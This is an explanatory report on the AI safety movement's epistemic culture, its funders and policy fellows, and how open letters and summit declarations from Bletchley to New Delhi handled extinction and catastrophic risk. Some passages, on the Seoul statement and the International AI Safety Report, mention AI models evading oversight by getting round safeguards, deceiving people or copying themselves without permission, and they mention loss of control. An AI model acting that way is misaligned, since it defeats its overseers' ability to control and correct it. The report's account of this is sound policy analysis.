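Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). Princeton CITP, the university centre where Ahmed presented the work, names her collaborators as Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. The paper calls AI safety an "epistemic community", a group that shares both values and ways of producing knowledge. Its "epistemic culture" is roughly the habits by which members decide what counts as a good argument and whom to trust. On this account, moral convictions and factual beliefs spread together, so a student who joins to do good also learns which forecasts to take seriously.

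*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) examines online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It describes its method as an ethnography, in which the researchers observed forums, forecasting platforms and competitions.

Online community-building includes career advice. The advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, rates technical AI safety research a "priority path", according to *AI safety*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Community members also run courses and university groups. The forum index *AI alignment fieldbuilding* lists a post whose title reports that the share of people working on AI safety rose from 5% to 37% after a 2022 course. This doesn't prove the course caused the rise, since people who sign up may already be planning to enter the field.

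Forecasts turn a vague worry into a number that people can argue about and plan a career around. In an early example from 2011, Shane Legg told readers of LessWrong that he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. Research papers such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* reach people who would never visit a forum like LessWrong.

Prizes pay outsiders to work on the community's questions. In 2022 the Future Fund, the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that improved its assumptions about the future of AI. The contest invited people to challenge the fund's beliefs, but the fund chose which beliefs the prizes covered. Some prizes depended on a panel of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed, and Beckstead, who had developed longtermism in his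 thesis and then worked at the fund, wrote that the prizes were now very unlikely to be paid.

Ahmed and her colleagues deliberately left AI ethics and other neighbouring communities out of their study. Many academic fields have conferences, prizes and in-jokes, so without a comparison the study cannot establish that AI safety is unusually closed. Explaining how people came to a belief also doesn't settle whether the belief is true.

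*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article published by Transformer in late 2025, gives more direct evidence of insularity. Many researchers publish on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Working on alignment professionally is not enough to join the Forum, where new members must earn "significant trust" from existing ones. Many researchers also share offices, homes and social circles in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, collected the reasons researchers outside universities gave for avoiding academic venues. One was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Transformer's main funder is also the field's largest funder, which makes the criticism more credible than it would be from a rival.

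Later writers have drawn different lessons from Ahmed's work. *Epistemic Norms* treats the closeness of the community as a fault in its research practice and proposes rules, such as mandatory public sharing of research materials, that would let outsiders check the community's claims. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness, stresses the overlapping funding networks and cites an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that the movement's ideas descend from eugenics. It also objects that developers designed their safety frameworks internally rather than through public consultation. The published policies support that objection, since the companies wrote them and chose the thresholds. However, shared funding is poor evidence of where the movement's ideas came from a century ago.

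### How the largest funder changed its mind

*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws on 46 interviews conducted between 2016 and 2021 with people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism, and on another 15 about AI safety. Most of the interviews took place before ChatGPT's release, when the field offered less money and prestige.

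Some interviewees chose AI safety for moral rather than scientific reasons. A graduate student in computer science at first rejected the arguments for it because they conflicted with what he knew about machine learning, but thinking about the welfare of future people changed his mind. A computer science professor avoided the topic, which he considered fringe, because he feared losing his grants and being unable to support his students. Money clearly contributed to both the field's growth and its slowness, but of these two people, it affected only the professor's decision.

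The researchers also traced how Holden Karnofsky came to support the cause. In 2011 Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend a grant to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, later called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He agreed with many of its most controversial views, including that unfriendly AI was an existential risk, but he objected to the institute itself. He knew little about AI research, so he looked to the opinions of better-informed people, and few of them endorsed the institute.

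By 2015 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. That summer Altman had proposed Moskovitz as one of five governors of his laboratory. After Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and he knew of nobody who had thought harder about the risks than Bostrom or MIRI's staff. He therefore stopped counting their lack of outside endorsement against them.

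That was a reasonable inference if the field did not exist, but it weakened the main check on his judgement. It also shows that the idea came before the money at first. Once Open Philanthropy began making large grants, funding could also promote the idea, because a student or a think tank could find a salary for work that previously had almost no funding.

### The grants

| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
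|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million over five years |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | Long-Term Future Fund | 327 grants | $12.16 million |
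| 2023 | Good Ventures | Horizon Institute for Public Service | $11.8 million |

Musk made his gift to the Future of Life Institute the year after he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter. The institute spent about $7 million of it on 37 research projects. Six years later, a cryptocurrency donation had brought the institute's endowment to $665.8 million, so the early grants are a poor guide to its later resources.

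Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains the most disputed grant in the table. The foundation gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee safety and governance. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's other foundation, filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, but noted that OpenAI then spent most of its effort on advancing the technology. The funder said at the time that it wanted influence over a developer, and it expected to achieve more through the partnership than through the money.

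Some of the sharpest objections to Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI came from people who also worried about AI risk. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He thought it endorsed OpenAI as a safety project, to the detriment of the other groups the foundation supported. The OpenAI grant was eight times what MIRI received in October 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017), which names Beckstead as the investigator for the MIRI grant.

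*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff's history of the field's donors, describes a continuing argument over what would have happened without Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics inside the movement say the grant helped OpenAI speed up AI and so increased the danger. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, perhaps a little later, and that the grant bought some say over its safety work. The first defence weakens the second. Donors had pledged OpenAI $1 billion in 2015, and if another $30 million made little difference to it, the money alone gave Open Philanthropy little leverage.

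In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant recalled that Altman had invited the foundation to join the board and would not have minded a refusal, so he was not selling a seat to close a deal. The discussion also includes a warning that it is hard to establish what any one director changed. Karnofsky may have had influence because the founders valued his advice, in which case the size of the grant is a poor measure of that influence.

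Smaller grants probably did more to create a profession. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the Long-Term Future Fund, which takes donations through effective altruism's website and pays for many individual projects. Its average grant was about $37,000, enough to support somebody while they tried out the field. The fund accepted half the applications that passed an initial screening. Fifty-two recipients, whose grants totaled $1.41 million, asked it not to publish reports on them, so even a funder's own published records can be incomplete.

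### People who moved between funders, developers and government

Paul Christiano, now a director of the OpenAI Foundation, has had ties to most of the organisations discussed here. He attended OpenAI's founding dinner and later led its safety team. After leaving, he founded the Alignment Research Center, where the evaluation group METR began as a project. Transformer reports that by late 2025 he was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and his wife was a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

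METR has hired from Coefficient and 80,000 Hours, and several of its researchers used to work for the companies whose models it tests. Its ties to those companies create an obvious potential conflict of interest. The staff list doesn't show whether METR evaluates them leniently, and its public disagreement with Anthropic over the August 2026 risk report is better evidence on that question.

Jason Matheny links the developers to Washington. He founded CSET, became chief executive of the research organisation RAND, and was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until the end of 2023. That October he told RAND staff that the organisation's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming White House executive action, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. His statement is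 stronger evidence of influence than a list of jobs because he named the policies, though he was praising his own organisation's work.

Some of the same people invested in the companies. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who was then MIRI's largest donor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in DeepMind. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. An investor can sincerely want a careful company to win the race, but he also profits if it does. Grants to universities and charities do not create that particular conflict.

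The network's formal power over a developer was probably greatest in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. VentureBeat reported that all the directors who did not work for OpenAI had connections to effective altruism, though "connections" could mean anything from belief to a past employer. Most of OpenAI's staff then threatened to leave, and Altman was back in charge within five days.

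### Politico's investigations

In 2023 Politico published investigations on both sides of the Atlantic. Laurie Clarke reported from London in "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans". AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* cites her report to support a wider complaint that fears about existential risk often overshadowed the harms companies were already causing.

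Sunak had other sources for the idea. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed him that year on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to New Statesman (2026), so the subject could have reached his agenda without a charity's help. The two channels were not completely separate, because Hassabis's company had early ties to the same circle. Still, a link between a British adviser and an effective altruist funder is not enough to explain the government's interest.

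*Catalogue of Politico reports and other cited articles*, a LessWrong post, describes Brendan Bordelon's series from Washington on groups funded by Open Philanthropy. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised his October article, which reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was relying on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to lead on AI legislation, and each of the three had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI, also had such a fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI.

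Many of these fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to pay people who work in government. Horizon had placed fellows with nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices by 2025, according to the Washington Examiner, as well as in the White House and the departments of defence and commerce. Many later received permanent jobs.

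Lazzaro described the operation as covert, and some of Politico's sources called it a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". "The AI industry" is too broad a description, because Horizon's main donors are charitable foundations and one of its fellows worked in support of export controls, which reduce American chipmakers' sales. But the complaint has some basis, since Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and one fellow had just left OpenAI.

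Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and does not screen applicants for ideology, and that the host offices decide what fellows do. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Pentagon, told VentureBeat that officials had worked on AI risks long before effective altruists arrived and that it was wrong to think anyone had duped them. Beall was defending his own former department, but if he is right about the timing, officials may have welcomed fellows because they wanted help with a concern they already had.

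### How large the sums were

Open Philanthropy had given $330 million for work on AI risk by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff, or roughly $40 million a year since its programme began. It gave more than $205 million between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer. In a small research field, a donor that large can decide which organisations exist and which questions young researchers study. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed Anthropic's leadership and "associated grantmakers" for making one kind of research into the inner workings of models fashionable.

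The sums are modest compared with the technology industry's. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022 alone. That is about a fifth of what Open Philanthropy had given the field by 2023, and almost six times Good Ventures' donation to Horizon that year. The comparison is rough because the companies also lobby on taxes, privacy and competition, while most of the philanthropic money went to research and training.

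AI ethics had wealthy backers too. In November 2023 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, close to what Coefficient gave for AI risk over the next two years. However, the foundations' money was pledged rather than paid, and it was for a broader subject than AI ethics.

### From funding to influence

Fellows may change the views of the offices they join, or offices that already care about AI may be more likely to ask for fellows. To tell which, a researcher would need to compare similar offices with and without fellows, or find a fellow's wording in a bill. Public reporting mostly contains neither kind of evidence. In August 2025, for instance, Senator Jim Banks introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. He had hosted a Horizon fellow, but his office did not answer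 when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

Disagreements among the people involved also count against the idea of one coordinated plan. In July 2024, a post urging 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI's vacancies from its job board was among the most popular in the LessWrong index. Taillandier and colleagues found tension between the movement's leaders, who increasingly prioritised existential risk, and members who had joined to fight poverty. Campos and Schiff describe donors who disagreed about whether OpenAI and Anthropic made the world safer or more dangerous. These people had plans and openly recruited and trained others to carry them out, but they did not agree on what governments or companies should do.

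Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young, who each had a fellow, joined Schumer in writing a roadmap for AI policy, released in May 2024. According to Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, the roadmap made headlines for its focus on innovation, although it included a section on safeguarding against AI risks. The fellows may have helped to get that section included. If their funders hoped to make existential risk the main subject of the Senate's work on AI, the roadmap suggests they did not succeed.

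## Open letters and summit declarations

It is easier to trace a politician's words to an open letter, which is public and dated, than to a grant or a job. In May 2023 several hundred scientists and executives signed a single sentence about the risk of extinction from AI, and less than four months later the president of the European Commission read it aloud in the European Parliament. Governments have never used the word "extinction" in an AI summit declaration. They wrote of "catastrophic" harm at Bletchley Park in 2023 and of "severe risks" in Seoul six months later, and the text they agreed on in New Delhi in 2026 does not contain the word "risk".

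### The Future of Life Institute's letters

The Future of Life Institute organised three of the four best-known letters and asked for more each time. In January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico, it asked only for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" while avoiding "potential pitfalls". An attached list of research priorities was more alarming, quoting a Stanford study on the possibility of people one day losing control of superintelligent systems. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and DeepMind's founders signed, as did Yann LeCun, who later dismissed such fears. The letter was mild enough for sceptics to sign, and the long list of respectable names helped persuade outsiders such as Holden Karnofsky that the subject was serious.

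The institute's letter of 22 March 2023 came a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It presented the dangers as a series of questions about propaganda, the loss of jobs, and whether people should build "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace them. More than 30,000 people signed, among them Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but no leading laboratory paused.

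In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The introduction listed fears ranging from people becoming economically obsolete to human extinction. The signatories included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. They had signed a warning of extinction two years earlier, but it contained no demands on them.

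### The Statement on AI Risk

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco directed by Dan Hendrycks, published a one-sentence warning on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..."

More than 350 people signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, according to Roose (2023) in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, along with Hinton, Bengio, the writers of the standard AI textbook and professors from Chinese universities. A former president of Estonia and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed, but nobody in Meta's leadership did. Meyer (2023) pointed out in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that Musk and Wozniak, the most famous supporters of the March letter,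 were also missing.

David Krueger, then at Cambridge, suggested using one sentence, hoping it would attract wider agreement than a letter. Hendrycks told reporters that longer statements can bury the main message and that "people might object to small details". The March letter had just run into this problem, with Altman complaining that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer remarked that the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced, but that it did leave out the pause.

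The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also had a social purpose. Its introduction explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. A belief is common knowledge when everyone holds it, knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know this too. A researcher who thinks she is alone in worrying about extinction has a reason to keep quiet, and a public list of colleagues who share her worry removes that reason. A forum post announcing the statement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, described the aim as moving existential risk from AI further into the "overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss without seeming extreme.

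Using "extinction" rather than "existential" probably also made the sentence easier to sign, because signatories did not need a view about humanity's long-term potential, the half of Bostrom's definition that critics find hardest to accept. They did not have to give a probability either. Someone who put the risk at one in a thousand and someone who put it at one in two could both sign, since both might want governments to treat it as a priority. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many experts took the possibility seriously, but they give almost no indication of how likely those experts thought it was.

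Critics complained that the sentence drew attention away from harms already happening. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about what companies were doing in the name of AI rather than about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. In the press release, Hendrycks did mention misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks to tackle alongside extinction, but they do not appear in the widely quoted sentence. Meyer also thought that the sentence's vagueness suited executives who did not want to limit their options.

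### From the statement to heads of government

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, was already discussing existential risk six days before the statement appeared. On 24 May 2023 he and his technology secretary, Chloe Smith, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. According to the government's account of the meeting, they discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". The account does not record who raised the existential threats.

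When the statement came out, Sunak shared it on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". A week later he announced that Britain would hold a summit on AI safety. In Washington, the White House press secretary was asked about the statement's warning of extinction and replied more generally that the country had to mitigate AI's risks to seize its opportunities. Governments later used roughly the same general language in their joint declarations.

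In July the United Nations (UN) secretary-general, António Guterres, told the Security Council that the creators of AI had themselves warned of catastrophic and existential risks. On 13 September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the whole sentence in her annual speech to the European Parliament. She also proposed an international panel of experts on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In a speech on 26 October, Sunak quoted the sentence too, but told the public not to lose sleep over the risk.

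All three attributed the warning to experts. By quoting experts, a leader can draw attention to the danger and to her plans for dealing with it without committing her government to the claim that AI might kill everyone. No other government has to agree to her speech, whereas every government that signs a joint declaration has to accept the wording as its own.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government planned its summit around what it called frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) listed the topics as "misuse, loss of control and societal harms". On the first day, the organisers held four roundtables about risk. Three covered the misuse of frontier AI to threaten global safety, unpredictable leaps in its abilities, and loss of control. The other covered its effects on society, including elections, crime and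 inequality.

So three of the four concerned extreme risks. In its introduction to the summit, the government said it did not mean to play down bias, misinformation or job losses, but thought existing national and international processes were better placed to deal with them. This argument is sound if those processes were working. People who thought they were not had reason to object to a new meeting of world leaders spending most of its time on dangers that had not yet arrived.

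The signed text has a different balance from the summit's programme. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union (EU) signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It begins with AI's benefits, then devotes a paragraph to human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, and calls all of these issues "critically important". It turns to frontier AI only after that, and describes the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

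The declaration refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is close to a textbook description of what AI safety researchers study, though it does not use the words "existential" or "extinction". Ten years earlier, hardly anyone outside a few institutes and online forums used "alignment" in that sense. The governments that signed the declaration included Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. They promised only to identify risks together, to develop policies that might differ from country to country, and to meet again.

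### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit and left "safety" out of its name. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration that gave safety, innovation and inclusivity equal weight. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. China signed neither. Both texts are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

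The ministers wrote of "severe risks", a weaker term than "catastrophic", but they were far more specific about where such risks might come from. They named models that could "meaningfully assist" people outside government in making chemical or biological weapons, and models able or inclined to escape human oversight by getting round their safeguards, deceiving people, or copying themselves and adapting without permission. This list closely resembles the dangers in the safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published. It is also the closest that governments have come to describing Bostrom's treacherous turn in a joint text.

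The ministers then agreed to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds.

Sixteen companies made firmer promises. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each would publish a safety framework before the French summit. The framework would define the level at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without further safeguards, and explain how the company would stay below it. If safeguards could not keep the risk below that level, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories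 included Meta, whose leaders had not signed the extinction statement, as well as Zhipu from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates.

The companies kept the right to set the thresholds themselves, with advice from governments "as appropriate". Bengio welcomed the promises but said they would need regulation behind them. Even so, the promises helped spread the idea of a capability threshold well beyond the social circles in San Francisco and London where it began. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from Naver in South Korea and G42 in the Emirates. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers, notes that legislators now use such documents as a reference. A company could adopt a framework because its government or its customers expected one, whatever its managers thought about extinction.

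### Paris, February 2025

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and hosted it with India. Before it opened, Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025) described a wider agenda that included climate, income inequality and bias. Transformer's *Leaked* reported that Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's envoy for the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them.

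The turn was therefore partly the host's choice, but it also had to do with money and rivalry. Trump had returned to the White House three weeks earlier and announced Stargate, a huge investment in computing. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just startled the industry with a cheap and capable model. Macron wanted some of the investment for France and advertised its electricity supply to data centre builders with the slogan "plug, baby, plug" (Euronews, 2025). Von der Leyen, who had read the extinction sentence to the European Parliament seventeen months before, announced an investment plan worth $206 billion and promised less bureaucracy.

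The American vice-president, JD Vance, said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and added that he had come to talk about opportunity. Hersey (2025) concluded in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* that safety and regulation had become fringe topics at best.

The summit's text mentions "risks" once, in a promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published it with a list of signatories that includes 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. The text does not include the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. The signatories commended the two earlier summits and took note of the companies' commitments.

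eTrade for all, a development platform, carried an analysis that defended the change as a move from speculative long-term risks to immediate and tangible ones. That would be a fair description if Paris had produced much on immediate risks. The signatories did discuss energy, jobs and inequality at length, but what they agreed on these subjects was mostly to study them, through "observatories" on energy use and employment, and to set up a platform for AI in the public interest. Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, found that negotiators had also scaled back their ambitions on human rights, job protection and the environment. Claire Fernandez, who directs the digital rights group EDRi, thought the summit had "completely ignored" AI's harms to people and the environment. Campaigners on extreme risk were just as disappointed. Investment,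 rather than present harms, had taken the place of extreme risk.

### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The British and American governments refused to sign the Paris statement for different reasons. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* quotes a British spokesperson as saying that it lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not go far enough into "harder questions around national security". Vance's speech suggests that the Americans found it too strong, or at least misdirected. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and the statement's title promised "Inclusive and Sustainable" AI at a time when the Trump administration was fighting programmes with similar names.

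Britain's explanation may be incomplete. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, had called the leaked draft little more than platitudes and argued that Britain should strongly consider declining to sign if the Americans did. A wish to stay close to Washington would also have led Britain to refuse. The draft contained no warnings of extinction, so neither country was refusing to endorse one.

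### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series to take place in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, had said in Paris that some people worried about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but that only humans held the key to their own future. His government built the summit around access to AI, skills and economic growth.

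India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries among the endorsers, including the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Iran, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The endorsers wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The Bletchley Declaration had described "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" as "especially urgent". The newer sentence refers to "security aspects" rather than "risks" and calls the work important rather than urgent. The wording is otherwise similar enough to suggest that somebody adapted the older sentence, though diplomats often reuse stock phrases.

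The declaration gave no more attention to present harms. The words "safety", "bias", "privacy" and "rights" do not appear in it, while "voluntary" appears ten times. Companies at the summit made new promises concerning evidence about how people use AI and how it affects jobs, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). None of these promises was similar to the Seoul promise to hold back a model.

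The table sets the texts side by side.

| Summit | Text | Signatories | Strongest risk words | Place of present harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, UK, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, with the US and China | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | A full paragraph, before the one on frontier AI |
| Seoul, South Korea and UK, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU, without China | "broad range of risks" | Rights, privacy and digital divides, as general aims |
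| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU, without China | "severe risks" | Privacy, energy use and vulnerable groups, mostly in separate sections |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at first | "deemed intolerable" | Not their subject |
| Paris, France and India, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US and UK | "risks of AI to information integrity" | Most of the text, with few firm promises |
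| New Delhi, India, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund, with the US, UK and China | "potential security aspects" | Energy and retraining only |

### How bargaining softens a word

Summit declarations work by consensus, so a strong word stays in only if no government firmly objects. Jessica Galissaire, an analyst who told Euronews that she knew the diplomatic side of such negotiations, said that states drafting together look for the "smallest common denominator", which often produces a weak text or platitudes. The more signatories there are, the more likely it is that one will object. If each signatory had a 5% chance of rejecting a word, independently of the others, the word would have a 0.95^29, or about 23%, chance of staying in with the 29 signatories of Bletchley. With the 92 endorsers of New Delhi, the chance would be 0.95^92, or just under 1%.

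Governments do not decide independently, and some have more influence than others. The number of signatories alone also does not determine how specific a text is. At Seoul, the 28 signatories of the ministers' statement accepted much more specific language about danger than the 11 signatories of the leaders' declaration. Ministers responsible for technology may have found it easier than heads of government to agree on technical detail.

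Words like "catastrophic" are useful in such talks because they let governments cover extinction without asserting that it could happen. A government that thinks human extinction is a real possibility can read the word that way, while one that regards it as science fiction can think of a cyberattack on a power grid. "Severe" is broader still. Officials can also attach a test to it, such as whether a model helps people make a chemical weapon, which would be hard to do with extinction. "Security aspects" requires even less agreement, since it could refer only to data theft.

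Most of the direct evidence of bargaining comes from the Paris summit. An early draft seen by Hersey contained the sentence "We committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the promises made at the earlier summits. In the final text, governments only "note" those promises. Negotiators also dropped a reference to the network of national AI safety institutes. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a version sent to EU governments on 7 February, has a footnote limiting the text to civil uses of AI, in line with earlier summits. Governments never negotiated over military uses, which include some of the older routes to catastrophe.

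The claim that bargaining softened the Bletchley declaration rests on inference. A week before the summit, its host was quoting experts on extinction, but the declaration his government negotiated warns only of "catastrophic" harm. Either other governments resisted the stronger word, or British officials expected resistance and never proposed it. Even in the second case, the prospect of bargaining softened the language.

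India's declaration may have been less contested. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, already lacks the word "risk" and differs from the final text only in minor wording. Somebody may have removed stronger language earlier, or the hosts may have left it out from the start, as the French largely did. The choice of host therefore matters a good deal, because the host writes the first draft and everyone else has to argue for additions.

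### Where experts kept the stronger words

At Bletchley, governments also commissioned a scientific report from Bengio. In a statement to Parliament, a UK minister said its purpose was to build a shared understanding of frontier AI's capabilities and risks. An interim version appeared in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition, now called the International AI Safety Report, followed in January 2025, and the second in February 2026. About a hundred experts worked on each full edition, with advisers nominated by about thirty countries and by the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

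The 2025 International AI Safety Report, written by Bengio's team, defines loss of control as a hypothetical situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It acknowledges that some experts think this could result in human extinction. The report says experts disagree about how likely the scenario is. Some consider it implausible, others consider it likely, and a third group thinks it has a modest probability but deserves attention because so much is at stake. The report is more informative than the one-sentence 2023 statement or any of the declarations because it presents both the possibility and the disagreement about its likelihood.

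Bengio's experts could write this because they have the final say over the report's content, although governments can comment on drafts. In the IPCC, by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which gives them a chance to soften it but makes it harder for them to disown. Because governments don't approve Bengio's report in this way, they are freer to ignore it. The leaders in Seoul wrote that they intended to use such assessments to guide their policies, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions the report. In Paris it was confined to a side event, and a former Chinese vice-minister, Fu Ying, told Bengio that it was "very, very long" and that she had read only the first 100 of its 400 pages in Chinese. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* likewise found that people discussed loss of human control in Paris at side events, while the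 leaders talked about accelerating progress.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second scientific body, the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance where countries can discuss the panel's findings. It approved the panel's members in February 2026 over American objections. Both the panel and the dialogue deal only with non-military AI. The panel resembles what von der Leyen had asked for after quoting the extinction sentence, but her speech may not have led to it, since UN advisers were working on similar proposals at the time.

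At the UN, too, the strongest language has come from individuals rather than from texts that states agreed on. Guterres and, in September 2026, Altman warned the Security Council of existential and catastrophic risk. The General Assembly's first resolution on AI, adopted by consensus in March 2024, was titled "Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development".

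The next summit will bring the two processes closer together. Switzerland will host it in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and other UN partners. ANI's *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026) describes the summit's focus as human-centred, trustworthy and inclusive AI. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that the Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out its plans and has set aside nearly 6 million francs.

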